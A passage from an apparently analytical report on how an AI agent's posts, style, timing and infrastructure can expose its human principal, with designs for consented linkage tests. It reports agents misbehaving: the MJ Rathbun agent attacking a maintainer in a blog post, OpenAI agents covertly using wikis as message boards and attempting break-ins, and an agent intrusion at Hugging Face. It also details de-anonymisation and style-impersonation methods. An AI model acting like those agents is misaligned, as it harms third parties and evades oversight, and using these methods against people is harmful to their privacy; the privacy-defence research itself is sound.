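All these studies relied on what people had said about themselves or what others had published about them. For the split Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues tried to keep out automated accounts by excluding any that averaged more than 24 comments a day or had names ending in "bot" or "gpt". An agent's account differs from a person's in ways that could make its principal easier or harder to identify.

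An agent can omit facts more consistently than a person can, which should help a great deal if the film results are any guide. The model and the forum also influence what an agent writes about. Since Moltbook agents resembled their owners only slightly, a prober who uses shared interests to match an agent's posts to its principal's old Reddit account will probably do worse than the 68% achieved when matching two halves of one person's comments. But an explicit fact such as "My human is a paediatric nurse in Leeds" is as useful to a prober as the same statement from the nurse, and an agent with its principal's profile in its prompt may mention such facts more readily than she would.

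Agents also get facts wrong. If an agent describes a nurse as a doctor, the prober will search the wrong register. But an occasional slip offers little protection, because the extraction stage summarises the whole account and the correct version will probably appear more often. Consistent false facts would protect the principal better, and a principal might be tempted to have the agent invent some.

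In a similar test, Paleka and colleagues planted false details online about one volunteer, 爱范儿 reports. These included a fictional girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a wrong birth year and altered internship dates. The agent noted in its dossier that the person was engaged in mild deliberate obfuscation. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect, and the agent used about 5% more of its budget as a result. But the agent could check the lies against the volunteer's long true record. False details could work better for a pseudonymous account, which may have no such record.

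An agent that follows Anthropic's constitution also shouldn't present an invented life as true. Invented facts may happen to fit a real person, such as one of the nurse's colleagues, who could then be mistaken for her.

The published recall figures are therefore probably too high for an agent that reveals only a few approved facts, but not necessarily for one that chats freely about its principal.

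### A linkage test with a real principal

This test needs a real principal, because the invented one from the earlier tests has left no traces on the web for a prober to find. The assessor needs the real principal's written consent to a search that may turn up things she would rather nobody knew. The principal should decide beforehand who will see the results and when they will delete them. Her relatives haven't consented, so the prober should record only what is needed to support a match.

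The prober can be a person or an agent with web search, and must not know the principal. The search must not run on her computer or under her account, because the software might then put her name in the prober's context. The prober receives everything the agent has published, including its handle and profile, and may name one person or nobody.

An assessor who tests only one principal can learn more by varying the amount of text. Separate probers could receive 25, 50, 100 and 200 posts, so that earlier guesses don't influence later ones. If the right name first appears at 100 posts, the assessor can remove one fact at a time and repeat the search to see which facts the prober needed. Recording the shortlist also helps, because a principal ranked second out of thousands is still at risk of being identified.

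The test should then be repeated with a list of candidates, since an employer or an ex-partner will have one. Suppose the list has 30 nurses, all of whom must consent because the probers will look into their lives too. Half of the probers get a list that includes the principal and half get one without her, and they don't know which they have. Any name the second group gives is a false accusation. If the probers are as confident about those names as about the right one, their confidence is little evidence that a name is correct.

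Open-web searches will sometimes produce a stranger's name, which the assessor should count as a wrong guess and delete, without contacting anyone. The assessor should also report refusals separately from abstentions, because a real prober may use a model that doesn't refuse. Lermen and colleagues combined the two in their interview test, 22 of 33 cases in all, so readers can't tell how often the model refused and how often it lacked evidence.

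The assessor can also start with the principal, by having someone compile a dossier on her and comparing it with the agent's posts. A prober could use any fact that appears in both to confirm her identity, so each one belongs in the "never" class unless it fits nearly everyone on the likeliest candidate list. This comparison needs repeating more often than the rest of the assessment, because a fact that was harmless when the agent published it can later be linked to the principal's name, for example by a holiday photograph her sister posts.

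## Whether the principal's writing style shows through

Even if an agent reveals no identifying facts, its posts might read like its principal's writing. Stylometry identifies authors by measurable writing habits, and for most of its history it needed samples of each suspect's work. Some language models can now name a writer from a single text. An agent is an unusual target for either method because a model writes most of its sentences.

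### How stylometry works

*Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) traces the field back to Mendenhall in 1887 and to Mosteller and Wallace in 1963. Mosteller and Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, essays on the US constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym. They compared how often Hamilton and Madison used ordinary words such as "upon". Most of their evidence came from function words, such as "the", "of" and "by", which hold a sentence together but reveal little about its subject. Writers use these words constantly, whatever the topic, and seldom choose them deliberately.

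Burrows' Delta is a standard way to compare such habits. The analyst counts how often each text uses each of the most common words, then scores each count by how far it is above or below the average for all the texts. This gives a less common word as much influence as "the". The distance between two writers is the average difference between their scores. Desai and colleagues used a version with 150 common words and 16 habits of punctuation and layout, such as semicolons, dashes and one-sentence paragraphs.

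Punctuation habits can be distinctive. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe a man who murdered his wife and then wrote to her family in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because she used them for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

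Programs also count short sequences of characters. Four characters are enough to capture a word ending or a comma before "but", and the method works on misspelt text. But these counts pick up an author's subjects along with the style, since a sequence like "nurs" comes from words about nursing.

Newer tools learn which habits to look for. LUAR, a neural network trained on Reddit posts, turns texts into embeddings so that those by the same author end up close together. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested it on Amazon reviews of about 700 words, each on a different kind of product. Two reviews by one person were closer together than two by different people about 96% of the time. If that rate held for the hospital's 600 nurses, the writing of about 23 of them would, on average, be closer to an anonymous text than the real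 author's other writing would be.

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) shuffled the words of each text to test whether LUAR, an authorship-attribution model, responds to style or to subject. LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%. The accuracy of an embedding model built to capture meaning fell only from 38.5% to 36%, because the shuffled texts still contained the same topic words.

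Early studies mostly compared a text with the writing of a few possible authors. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), by Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, extended the comparison to 100,000 bloggers. Their program ranked the right blogger first about 20% of the time. When they let it skip doubtful cases, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about half as many authors.

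That was a closed set, meaning the true author was always on the list. In an open set the author may not be on the list, so the program also has to recognise when nobody fits. A forum reader who wonders who runs an agent faces an open set. The hospital would have a closed set if it were right that one of its own nurses was responsible.

### One text and no list of suspects

Desai and colleagues gave a model one text and asked who wrote it, without providing the list. The model had no web search, tools or samples of anyone's writing, so it could use only what it had learned in training. The strongest model they tried was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

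Their largest test used 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or said who wrote them, so no model could have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé, who had helped run the conference, ran this test alone so that his co-authors never saw the reviews. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, less than two months older, identified 49%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test whose weights anyone can download, identified 5%.

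Some of this success comes from knowing who works on what. In a test on 34 new research papers, Opus 5.5 named a co-author of 12% when it saw only five keywords, 53% when it saw the title and abstract, and 76% when it saw the full text. For the keywords and abstracts, it had to suggest two people who worked on the problem. The full text adds arguments and citations as well as style, so the last increase doesn't measure style alone. Fable 5.2's explanations also combine subject matter and style. It identified one journal reviewer from a self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view of how income relates to happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax.

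Reddit is closer to an agent's setting. The researchers collected 1,258 recent comments of at least 200 words, leaving out any that contained the writer's username or linked to a personal page. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of them, which links the comment to an account but does not give the writer's real name. Its success depended heavily on how much the writer had posted from that account.

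| Account's posts and comments in that community over a year | Comments tested | Accounts Fable 5.2 named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The model's familiarity with the writer best predicted whether it would identify them. The researchers gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it would identify than the accounts' activity was. Raising Fable 5.2's computation setting from lowest to highest also increased its accuracy, from 8% to 38% on slightly familiar accounts and from zero to 8% on unfamiliar ones.

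A writer can't undo a model's familiarity with their style by deleting old posts it has already trained on. This is much less of a problem for a nurse who has published almost nothing than for a prolific blogger.

On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those answers were correct. Desai and colleagues conclude that a prober can rely on such answers almost every time, but this conclusion is too strong for a forum where the model knows few of the principals. If it could name only 10 principals among 1,000 agents and made errors at the same rate as in the study, only about 15% of its confident answers would be right.

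### What an AI rewrite removes

Accuracy falls sharply when a model has written the text. Desai and colleagues sorted recent journal reviews and research papers with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing.

| Pangram's label | Reviews whose writer Fable 5.2 named | Papers with a co-author it named |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45.4% of 571 | 84.8% of 34 |
| Mixed | 23.8% of 218 | 41.1% of 56 |
| AI | 3.5% of 770 | 13.3% of 30 |

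The prose accounts for only part of the difference. Researchers who have a model write their reviews may be less well known than those who write their own, and the instruction in the prompt to identify a human author may not suit text that a model wrote.

Malik and Awan avoided the first problem by testing the same texts before and after a rewrite. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite blog posts, emails and news articles for clarity and professionalism. They then tried to identify each text's author with LUAR and with an older kind of program that counts sequences of characters and words. Both methods chose from a fixed list of candidates.

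| Texts | Authors | LUAR, before and after | Character and word counts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% → 15.0% | 81.0% → 42.5% |
| Enron emails | 20 | 71.3% → 18.8% | 93.8% → 65.1% |
| Reuters news | 25 | 71.0% → 70.0% | 91.0% → 81.0% |

The fall from 81.5% to 15% applies only to LUAR. On the same rewritten posts, the older program still identified 42.5% of the authors, perhaps because it also responds to words that reveal the topic. A principal should judge the risk by the higher figure, since a prober can use whichever tool works best.

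The importance of the subject is even clearer in the news articles. Each journalist covered a fixed beat, so an article's topic still pointed to its author after the rewrite. A test using function words alone became much less accurate, which shows that the rewrite did change the journalists' style.

Malik and Awan also pooled several messages by each of 20 bloggers. With eight original posts per person, LUAR identified everyone. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off near 50% as more posts were added. They took this as evidence that pooling doesn't restore a lost identity. But a 50% risk is high for someone trying to hide, and ten times the chance of guessing correctly among 20 people.

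The rewriting model's small size probably matters little, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash reduced LUAR's accuracy on the blogs by about 60 percentage points, nearly as much as the small model did. The extent of the rewriting mattered more. Correcting only grammar and spelling lowered the older program's accuracy on the blogs by 5 points, but rewriting with an instruction to preserve the author's voice still removed most of what LUAR relies on.

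A more serious limitation is that both attribution methods were trained only on original writing. A prober who thinks a model wrote the posts can have the same model rewrite each suspect's known work and compare the results with the posts. Malik and Awan didn't try this, so their figures may understate what a well-prepared prober could recover. Their methods also use no information about the writers' lives and opinions, whereas a frontier model may have a great deal of it.

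Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 who wrote them. On private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers. Of 34 stories by authors it knew very well, Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 before the rewrite and 27 or 28 after. Fable 5.2, which did better than both models on the original texts, might identify more authors after a rewrite.

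The two studies' findings are more similar than their headline figures. In both, rewriting protected people who could be identified by their style but did little for those who could be identified by their subject matter.

### What the principal supplies

An agent's principal usually supplies even less of the wording than someone who has an assistant rewrite a draft, because the agent writes the post from scratch. The principal influences the post through the agent's instructions and memory. 10a Labs point out that owners' configuration files determine what a Moltbook agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. Owners' writing style seems to carry over only weakly, since the correlations between their style and their agents' were small.

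Models are also poor at copying an ordinary person's style. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o examples of people's emails, text messages and tweets and told it to rewrite another text in the same style. The results did not pass as the target's own writing in established authorship tests. Some tests rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Gupta and Ishihara gave six newer models samples by 100 Amazon reviewers and found that most of the models largely kept their own style.

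This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that none of the principal's style shows through. A text can fail to pass as someone's own and still resemble that person's writing slightly more than anyone else's. A slight resemblance may be enough to identify the principal if the prober is choosing among 20 people and has hundreds of posts to compare.

The exception in Gupta and Ishihara's study was Gemini 3 Pro, which seemed to be the best imitator until the researchers found that it had reused whole sentences from the samples. An agent with its principal's emails or old blog posts in its context could also copy sentences by accident. A search engine can find a copied sentence if the original is online, and colleagues may recognise one from an email. Principals also paste text into their instructions, such as a paragraph for the agent to use in an argument. That paragraph may be the only part of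 the account in the principal's own style.

In their work on detecting AI writing, Desai and colleagues make a useful distinction between a text's prose, meaning its words, and its ideas, which are what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and how the text is organised. Either can come from a person or a model. Many of an agent's posts are AI prose built on a mixture of the model's ideas and its principal's. In a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 correctly judged the source of the prose 94% of the time and the source of the ideas 97% of the time, averaged over the four combinations of human or AI prose with human or AI ideas.

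A prober could therefore use a model to pick out the posts that contain a person's ideas and study only those. Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas in 99% of documents for which a person had supplied the ideas and a model the prose, but it also reported them in about 11% of documents for which a model had supplied both. If 20 of an agent's 200 posts expressed its principal's ideas, Fable 5.2 would flag all or nearly all of those and about 19 others, leaving the prober about 39 posts to study instead of 200. The method may work less well on agents, because many of the test documents were human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, and these contain more of the person than a post based on a remembered opinion.

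Principals should not measure their own share of the writing with a formula. One popular approach scores how well a person's prompt predicts the final text. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) showed in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that the same articles could average 85% or 15% human depending on which prompt was on record. Telling the model to copy a few random ID strings from the prompt also raised the score.

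An opinion can identify someone however the agent words it. If a nurse has argued at three staff meetings that the hospital should count student nurses separately, and her agent makes the same unusual argument online, changing the style won't keep her anonymous. The arguments she has made at staff meetings therefore belong in her "never" class.

### The lab, the shared principal and the name

A prober may study an agent's style to learn which company's model writes the posts, whether two agents have the same principal, or who the principal is. The evidence is very different for each.

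A model can nearly always identify the lab behind an AI-written text if that lab is one of the largest. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 971 of 973 English texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including all 29 texts under 500 words. It recognised only 35% of texts from the other eight labs. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, perhaps because Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output, as US agencies have reported. It could almost never name the exact version of a recent model.

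The models gave similar descriptions of each lab's habits, such as Claude's spaces around dashes, GPT's omission of the comma before "and" in a list, and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks. Giving an agent a role may not hide such habits. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) trained a classifier that almost always recognised which model had written political statements in an assigned role, though the test had only 24 statements.

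Knowing the lab hardly narrows the list of possible principals. If a forum's agents were evenly divided among three labs, knowing the lab would provide 1.6 bits of information. The lab's identity is more useful to someone with legal powers, because it suggests which vendor has the account records.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on the question of a shared principal. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise which of 50 accounts had written a post or comment. It was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. Accounts often stick to their favourite topics, so the researchers repeated the test with only eight features of style, such as sentence length and how often the writer asks questions. Accuracy fell to 48.6% on Moltbook and 14.7% on Reddit, compared with 2% for guessing.

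Agents' accounts are easier to tell apart than people's, even though models are thought to write alike. This is partly because a few Moltbook accounts were extremely active and had very unusual styles. One wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks. An ordinary agent with a few dozen posts is probably harder to recognise.

The researchers didn't know who ran the accounts, so the study doesn't show that two agents with one principal resemble each other. It does suggest that a principal who abandons an account and starts another with the same model and persona file risks being linked to the old account, because the new one may well write like it. Two strangers who download the same persona template could also look like one principal with two accounts.

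False links would also overwhelm a search of a whole forum. Moltbook's 185,000 active agents form about 17 billion pairs, so a method that wrongly linked only one unrelated pair in a million would produce some 17,000 false links. A prober looking for a match to one account would make only 185,000 comparisons, and the same method would produce a false link in less than a fifth of such searches.

The AI-labelled reviews give the closest figures for how often a prober could name the principal, because the reviewer probably supplied some of the ideas and a model the wording. Fable 5.2 named 3.5% of those reviewers from one text each. An agent's principal would be at less risk than those reviewers if she has published little, and at more risk if the prober can read hundreds of posts. For most principals, the greater danger is probably an employer or ex-partner who has a short list of suspects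 and samples of everyone's writing.

An agent can also deliberately imitate another person's style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 166 Reddit users whom it knew well and could identify from their real comments, and had it write two comments in each user's style. When asked who had written the comments, it named the imitated user at least once for 74 of the 166. Someone could use an agent in this way to make an innocent person look like its principal.

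### Testing for style leakage

An easy first step is to ask several frontier models, in separate sessions, to rate their familiarity with the principal's name and each of her past and present usernames. The assessor should mix these with other people's names so that she doesn't stand out in the vendors' records. If every model gives the lowest rating, naming her from a single post is unlikely to work for now. The assessor should repeat the check when new models come out.

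Next, the assessor can ask a strong model who is behind the agent's posts, first one post at a time and then in batches. The assessor should use the API, because Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code but for only 14 through the API. Each question is worth asking five times, because when Fable 5.2 gave the same name for a Reddit comment in all five runs, the name was right about 77% of the time.

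To find out whether a principal's style shows through in her agent's posts, the assessor needs to run the same model for other principals as well as compare the posts with her own writing, because any similarity could come from the model. If the principal and Claude both use a lot of dashes, every Claude agent's writing will look a little like hers.

Suppose 20 people, including the principal, each give the assessor a sample of their writing and the files their agent would use. The assessor sets up 20 agents with the same model, software and instructions, and has them all reply to the same threads, so that the choice of subject can't identify anyone. A program or a strong model then tries to pair each agent with its principal. Random guessing would get one pair right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. Four correct pairs would be good evidence that this kind of agent leaks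 something about its principal.

The principal also needs a result for her own agent, so the assessor can check whether her writing is closer to that agent's posts than to those of the other 19. If it is about equally close to all of them, she writes like the model, and a prober cannot use the resemblance to tell which agent is hers.

Some variations help to find the source of a leak:

- The assessor removes all samples of the principals' own writing from the agents' files but keeps the facts and opinions. If the matcher does just as well, ideas are giving the principals away, not style.
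- The agents choose their own threads. Any improvement in matching shows how much their choice of subjects reveals.
- The same model rewrites each principal's sample before the matcher sees it. This is the stronger attack that Malik and Awan left out.
- Ten of the volunteers each get a second agent, and the matcher tries to find the pairs. A few agents with different principals should share a persona template, to show how often the matcher mistakes a common template for a common principal.

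Finally, the assessor should search the agent's posts for strings of words that also appear in the principal's emails, documents and public writing. Eight words in a row is a reasonable minimum length to start with. The other agents' posts will show which matches are stock phrases, and the principal can judge whether anyone would recognise the rest.

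## What timing, accounts and infrastructure reveal

An agent's posts also leave traces outside their wording. A forum shows when each post appeared and under which handle, and its server records the IP address that sent it. Restricting what the agent may say doesn't affect most of these traces.

### What posting times reveal about people

People sleep, so a frequent poster goes quiet at about the same time each day. Suppose an account is usually silent from 04:00 to 12:00 UTC. If the writer sleeps from 11 pm to 7 am, their local time is five hours behind UTC, which fits New York in winter.

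To infer a time zone from when the writer is active, the prober has to guess when the writer sleeps, and that guess can be badly wrong. A New Yorker who sleeps from 2 am to 10 am looks like a Californian with ordinary habits. A British nurse on permanent nights who sleeps from 9 am to 5 pm in winter looks like someone in Hawaii. If the estimate can be off by three hours either way, seven of the 24 hourly zones remain. Narrowing the zones that far would give the prober about 1.8 bits of information if people were spread evenly across them, slightly less than learning that a nurse works nights.

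Clock changes can help a prober narrow down where a writer lives. In 2026, most of the United States moved its clocks forward on 8 March and the European Union did so on 29 March. If an account's daily pattern shifts by an hour on one of those dates, the prober learns whether the writer follows the US or EU clock change, and can rule out countries that never change their clocks.

An employer can do much more with posting times, because it knows when its staff were at work. Suppose the nurse writes her own posts and never does so on shift, and each of her 599 colleagues is on shift a quarter of the time. Each post then rules out the colleagues who were working when it was written. After 20 posts at unrelated times, a colleague whose rota is independent of hers has a 0.3% chance of having been off shift for all of them, so about two colleagues remain. In practice, nurses who share her shifts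 would also remain, and if she wrote even one post during a break at work, the hospital could wrongly rule her out.

Neither method works on an agent that posts on a schedule, because its posts don't depend on when its principal is awake or free. OpenClaw prompts an agent every half hour, day and night, giving it 48 chances to post each day. The agent's replies depend on when other people write to it, so a plot of its activity may mostly show when those people are awake.

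### How the principal's hours come back

The principal's interventions are the most obvious way for the pattern to return. An agent that suddenly apologises, deletes a post or drops a subject may have just received an order, and the principal can only give orders while awake. Ten interventions at random times of day would leave an eight-hour gap somewhere about 26% of the time, so a gap among that few means little. With 20 interventions, the chance is below 1%. Twenty interventions that the nurse made off shift would be as useful to the hospital as 20 posts, provided the hospital could recognise them.

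Having the principal approve each post in advance makes the content safer, but the delays before replies can reveal when the principal is awake. A comment that arrives at midnight gets an answer in the morning, while one that arrives at noon may get an answer within minutes. A prober can use these delays without knowing when other people are active, because each delay is measured from a comment whose time is public.

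An agent that runs on a laptop may also stop whenever its principal closes the lid. Two agents on the same laptop would stop and restart together, so an observer could link their accounts even if they wrote about different topics in different styles.

Scheduled work can be even more revealing. Many principals want a private briefing when they wake up. If the agent also posts to the forum in that session, it may post at nearly the same minute every morning. A daily post at 12:00 UTC could come from New York at 7 am or from Singapore at 8 pm. But if the agent mentions "this morning's briefing", Singapore becomes unlikely, and if the post moves to 11:00 UTC on 8 March, when daylight saving time starts in New York, the prober can rule Singapore out. A job that runs at fixed intervals doesn't shift in this way.

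Agents that write code can disclose a time zone directly. Git, the program most developers use to keep track of changes, stamps each commit (a saved change) with the local time and its offset from UTC. An offset of +0545 fits only Nepal, while one that alternates between −0500 in winter and −0400 in summer fits the eastern side of North America. Git takes the offset from the computer's clock settings, so an agent on the principal's own computer uses her time zone. Rented servers often run on UTC, which reveals nothing about her. An agent on her computer may also use the name and email address in her Git settings, which would identify her without the time zone.

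### MJ Rathbun's unnamed operator

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then attacked him in an 1,100-word post on its own blog. Shambaugh recounts what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

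Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent, so he asked readers to help analyse its public activity. One of them, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet showing how to do this with GitHub records. Shambaugh extended the data and found 59 hours of continuous activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch.

Shambaugh took the lack of any break for sleep in the agent's activity as good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but this doesn't show where its operator lives. He also plotted the activity by time of day but didn't trust the result, because much of the activity was in response to other people. He thought the plot reflected the habits of American users more than the bot's. A prober could reduce this problem by counting only what the agent started by itself, though if the agent runs through the night,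 there might still be no pattern to find.

The account's name and picture didn't lead to the operator either. A reader traced the profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. Another reader pointed out that crab and lobster references are normal for OpenClaw agents.

The agent revealed that someone was giving it instructions. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that after the incident it had received guidance to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens arguing. The comment also gave a confused account of whether the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh gave it little weight. Even so, if an agent announces new instructions, a prober doesn't have to infer them from its behaviour.

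About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog, the operator had run the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data away from it. They had also switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything the agent did.

The separate machine probably protected the operator more than the short instruction in the agent's personality file not to leak private matters. Switching providers keeps each company from seeing the whole project, but it may help less than it seems to. Every company that the operator pays under a real name has a record of that name, and a court needs only one of those records to identify the operator.

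Shambaugh had invited the operator to prove anonymously that they controlled the agent, by sending him a code and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, and the personality file they shared matched one the agent had published, apart from a few lines missing at the end. A principal can therefore show that they control an agent without identifying themselves. Their account of events is much harder to verify. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that there had been no agent at all.

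When the operator came forward, their statement also gave probers new text to study. It had spelling mistakes and a distinct voice. Its apostrophes were curly, while those in the agent's posts were straight, which suggested that someone had pasted the statement from a word processor. Shambaugh reported finding a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, but he didn't share them because he thought a witch hunt would be unproductive.

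The operator was still unnamed when Shambaugh published that post. People with technical skills had tried hard to identify the operator from public records and failed, but the operator's anonymity also depended on the restraint of the person their agent had attacked. The case doesn't show whether the operator could stay hidden from GitHub or the model providers, which hold the account records.

### Attributing a swarm to OpenAI

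Probers had more evidence when the principal was a company. In September 2026, independent researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used it as a message board while working on test questions. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and attributed the agents to OpenAI.

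SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence for the attribution:

- The agents used more than 3,700 account names, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26".
- About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
- Addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June, browsing the way a person would. The editing stopped the next day.

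*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. This suggests a link to the company, but anyone can register such a name, and someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI might do so. The Azure addresses are even weaker evidence, because Azure has a vast number of customers.

The visits are better evidence, since an outsider can't easily browse from OpenAI's network. The editing stopped the day after the first visit. It had gone on for 29 days, so the chance of that timing was roughly 1 in 30 if the two events were unrelated. But OpenAI's staff could have had another reason to look, such as a tip that strangers were using the company's name. A moderator had also been deleting the agents' pages since earlier that month. The researchers inferred from the timing that OpenAI employees had probably discovered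 the agents and shut them down, which is reasonable but unproven.

The day after the report came out, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Unnamed employees had already told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks. An organisation that wants to stay anonymous can therefore be exposed by its staff as well as by its agent.

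People at the company left that trace through their visits, so the agents couldn't have prevented it. Individual principals run the same risk. A nurse who reads her agent's thread from a hospital computer leaves a similar trace, and the hospital may also keep a record of the sites its computers visit.

The evidence was weaker for the sites found later. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own AI agent use the published data to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were small, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers couldn't connect most of the new sites to any company, so Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites,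 researchers say*, describes the agents only as "seemingly" built by OpenAI.

Repeated habits can still identify a source indirectly, by linking new posts to a group whose source is known. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the public records of a web security service. It reports three attempts by agents to break into public data providers. It links the attempts against Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to the agents from the wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched, but it doesn't link the third, against the University of New Mexico, to those agents.

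Cable and colleagues considered the evidence of agent activity from 6 March onwards stronger than the evidence from November 2025, when the requests were simpler. They were also less confident that the same agents were responsible for the earlier requests. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues thought this activity probably overlapped with the attempt they had found, so at least part of their attribution looks right.

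The owners of the affected sites kept finding more cases. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation reported on 5 October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. As with DseWiki, outsiders made the activity public before OpenAI did.

OpenAI isn't known to have told these agents to conceal whom they worked for, so the case is weak evidence of how well such an order works. But it suggests that a principal with many agents is easier to trace than one with a single agent. Thousands of accounts produced enough names, addresses and repeated habits to form a pattern, and once one site revealed the company's identity, researchers could use that pattern elsewhere.

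### Two investigations of the same intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, shows that an investigator can have a lot of evidence without knowing whom it points to. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had used AI to reconstruct what happened, but it still didn't know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody could download.

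OpenAI also had part of the evidence without realising it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in one of its own tests, but nothing at that point connected the alert to Hugging Face.

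OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a third party's account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. It also reported finding the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same third-party account in its own investigation.

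Stolen credentials are much stronger evidence than similar phrases or matching hours, because long random strings don't match by accident. Neither company could make the comparison alone, since Hugging Face knew which credentials it had lost and OpenAI knew that its agents had some. OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source on 21 July, five days after the first disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

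A forum and a model vendor could similarly identify an ordinary principal by comparing their records. The forum has the exact text of each post, and the vendor may have a copy stored with the customer's account. A hundred words in the same order are nearly as distinctive as a credential. The comparison works only if the vendor still has the text and either agrees to search for it or is ordered to by a court.

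### Moltbook's open database

A prober could have collected identifying information from the forum Moltbook without anyone's cooperation. In early February 2026, Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at the security company Wiz, found that he could reach the forum's database without logging in. According to Fortune (2026), it contained users' email addresses, private messages between agents, and credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the forum. Nagli told Moltbook about the problem and helped fix it.

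The site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents that week, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, an average of about 94 agents each. The exposed email addresses could identify owners, and the ownership records could link all of an owner's agents to one another. There were 35,000 exposed addresses, more than the number of owners, so many were probably second addresses or belonged to people who had no agent.

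No instruction to an agent could have prevented this exposure, because the information came from registration, not from anything the agent wrote. An owner who had registered with an address used for nothing else would have revealed less, but many owners' Twitter accounts were publicly linked to their agents anyway.

The flaw also makes some of the evidence from Moltbook less trustworthy. Nagli could edit any existing post, and so could anyone else who found the flaw. A post from that period in which an agent names its owner could therefore be forged, and a prober who relies on it could accuse the wrong person.

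### A checklist of traces

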